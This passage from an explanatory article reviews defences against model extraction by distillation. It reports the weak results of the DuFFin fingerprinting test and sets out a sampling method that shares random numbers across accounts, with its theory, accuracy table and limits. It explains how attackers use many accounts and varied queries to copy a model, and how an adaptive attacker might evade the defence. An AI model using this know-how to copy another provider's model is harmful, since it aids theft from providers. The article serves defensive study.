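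The last defence, DuFFin, tests a suspect model on 508 multiple-choice questions and measures how often it agrees with the victim, without altering or marking the victim's answers. Copies should score higher than unrelated models, but they did so in only 2 of 12 pairwise comparisons. The highest score, 0.705, went to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model from the victim's family that was not trained on answers from the attack, so a provider relying on this test might accuse the wrong developer.

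The benchmark doesn't measure how much the altered or marked answers would harm honest customers, so its results can't show whether the defences would be worth deploying, even where they worked.

### Sharing randomness between accounts

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, May 2026) offers defenders a more encouraging result, with a method that leaves the quality of each answer unchanged. Large attacks usually need many accounts. Anthropic's allegations about distillation campaigns, for instance, involve some 24,000. The method makes the answers given to different accounts more alike, so extra accounts yield less new information.

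A language model normally uses fresh random numbers to choose among probable tokens. Under this defence, a secret rule supplies them:

1. The provider sorts each query into one of many groups by meaning.
2. It counts how many queries from that account have fallen into the group so far.
3. It derives the random numbers from the group and the count.

A customer who asks similar questions twice gets different random numbers each time, because the count has gone up. Within one account, the answers follow the same distribution as before and remain independent of each other. But if fifty accounts each send their first query in a group, all fifty queries get the same random numbers. The answers then tend to be alike, so the attacker's data are less varied than fifty independent answers would be.

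Diao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an attacker with $K$ accounts that send $T$ queries each, on a task that falls into $N$ groups. With ordinary sampling, the difference between the copy's training error and its error on new data shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{KT}$. With shared randomness, the rate becomes $1/\sqrt{NT}$, plus terms that depend on how well the groups fit the queries. The defence therefore helps most when the task covers far fewer groups than the attacker has accounts. The proof assumes that similar queries with the same random numbers produce similar answers.

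The victim in the language experiments was Qwen3.5-397B, which answered ten versions of each prompt. Versions in the same group shared their random numbers 70% of the time, to allow for sorting errors. The table gives the copies' accuracy.

| Test | Copy | Before training | Ordinary answers | Shared randomness | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
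| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

The experiment includes each copy's score before training, so it shows directly that the defence removed between a fifth and just under half of the benefit of training. All the copies still improved, so the defence makes extraction less effective but does not stop it.

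The experimental design favours the defender because ten rewordings of one question fall into the same group much more reliably than the varied questions a real attacker might send. The experiments used at least 7,500 groups, so they don't appear to match the case of few groups and many accounts, where the theory predicts the largest benefit. Diao and colleagues accept that the defence weakens as queries spread over more groups and that an attacker who adapts might restore some of the lost variety. They did not test an attacker who tries to do this, or reinforcement learning after the imitation stage.

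The defence does not reduce the quality or variety of answers for honest customers with one account. An organisation that sends similar queries from many accounts, such as a university running a large evaluation, would get less varied answers. Diao and colleagues suggest giving such users separate access.

None of the tests uses paired inputs, and the method does not work for the BERT-type models in the earlier attacks. Their answers involve no randomness, so a given pair gets the same label or span whichever account sends it.
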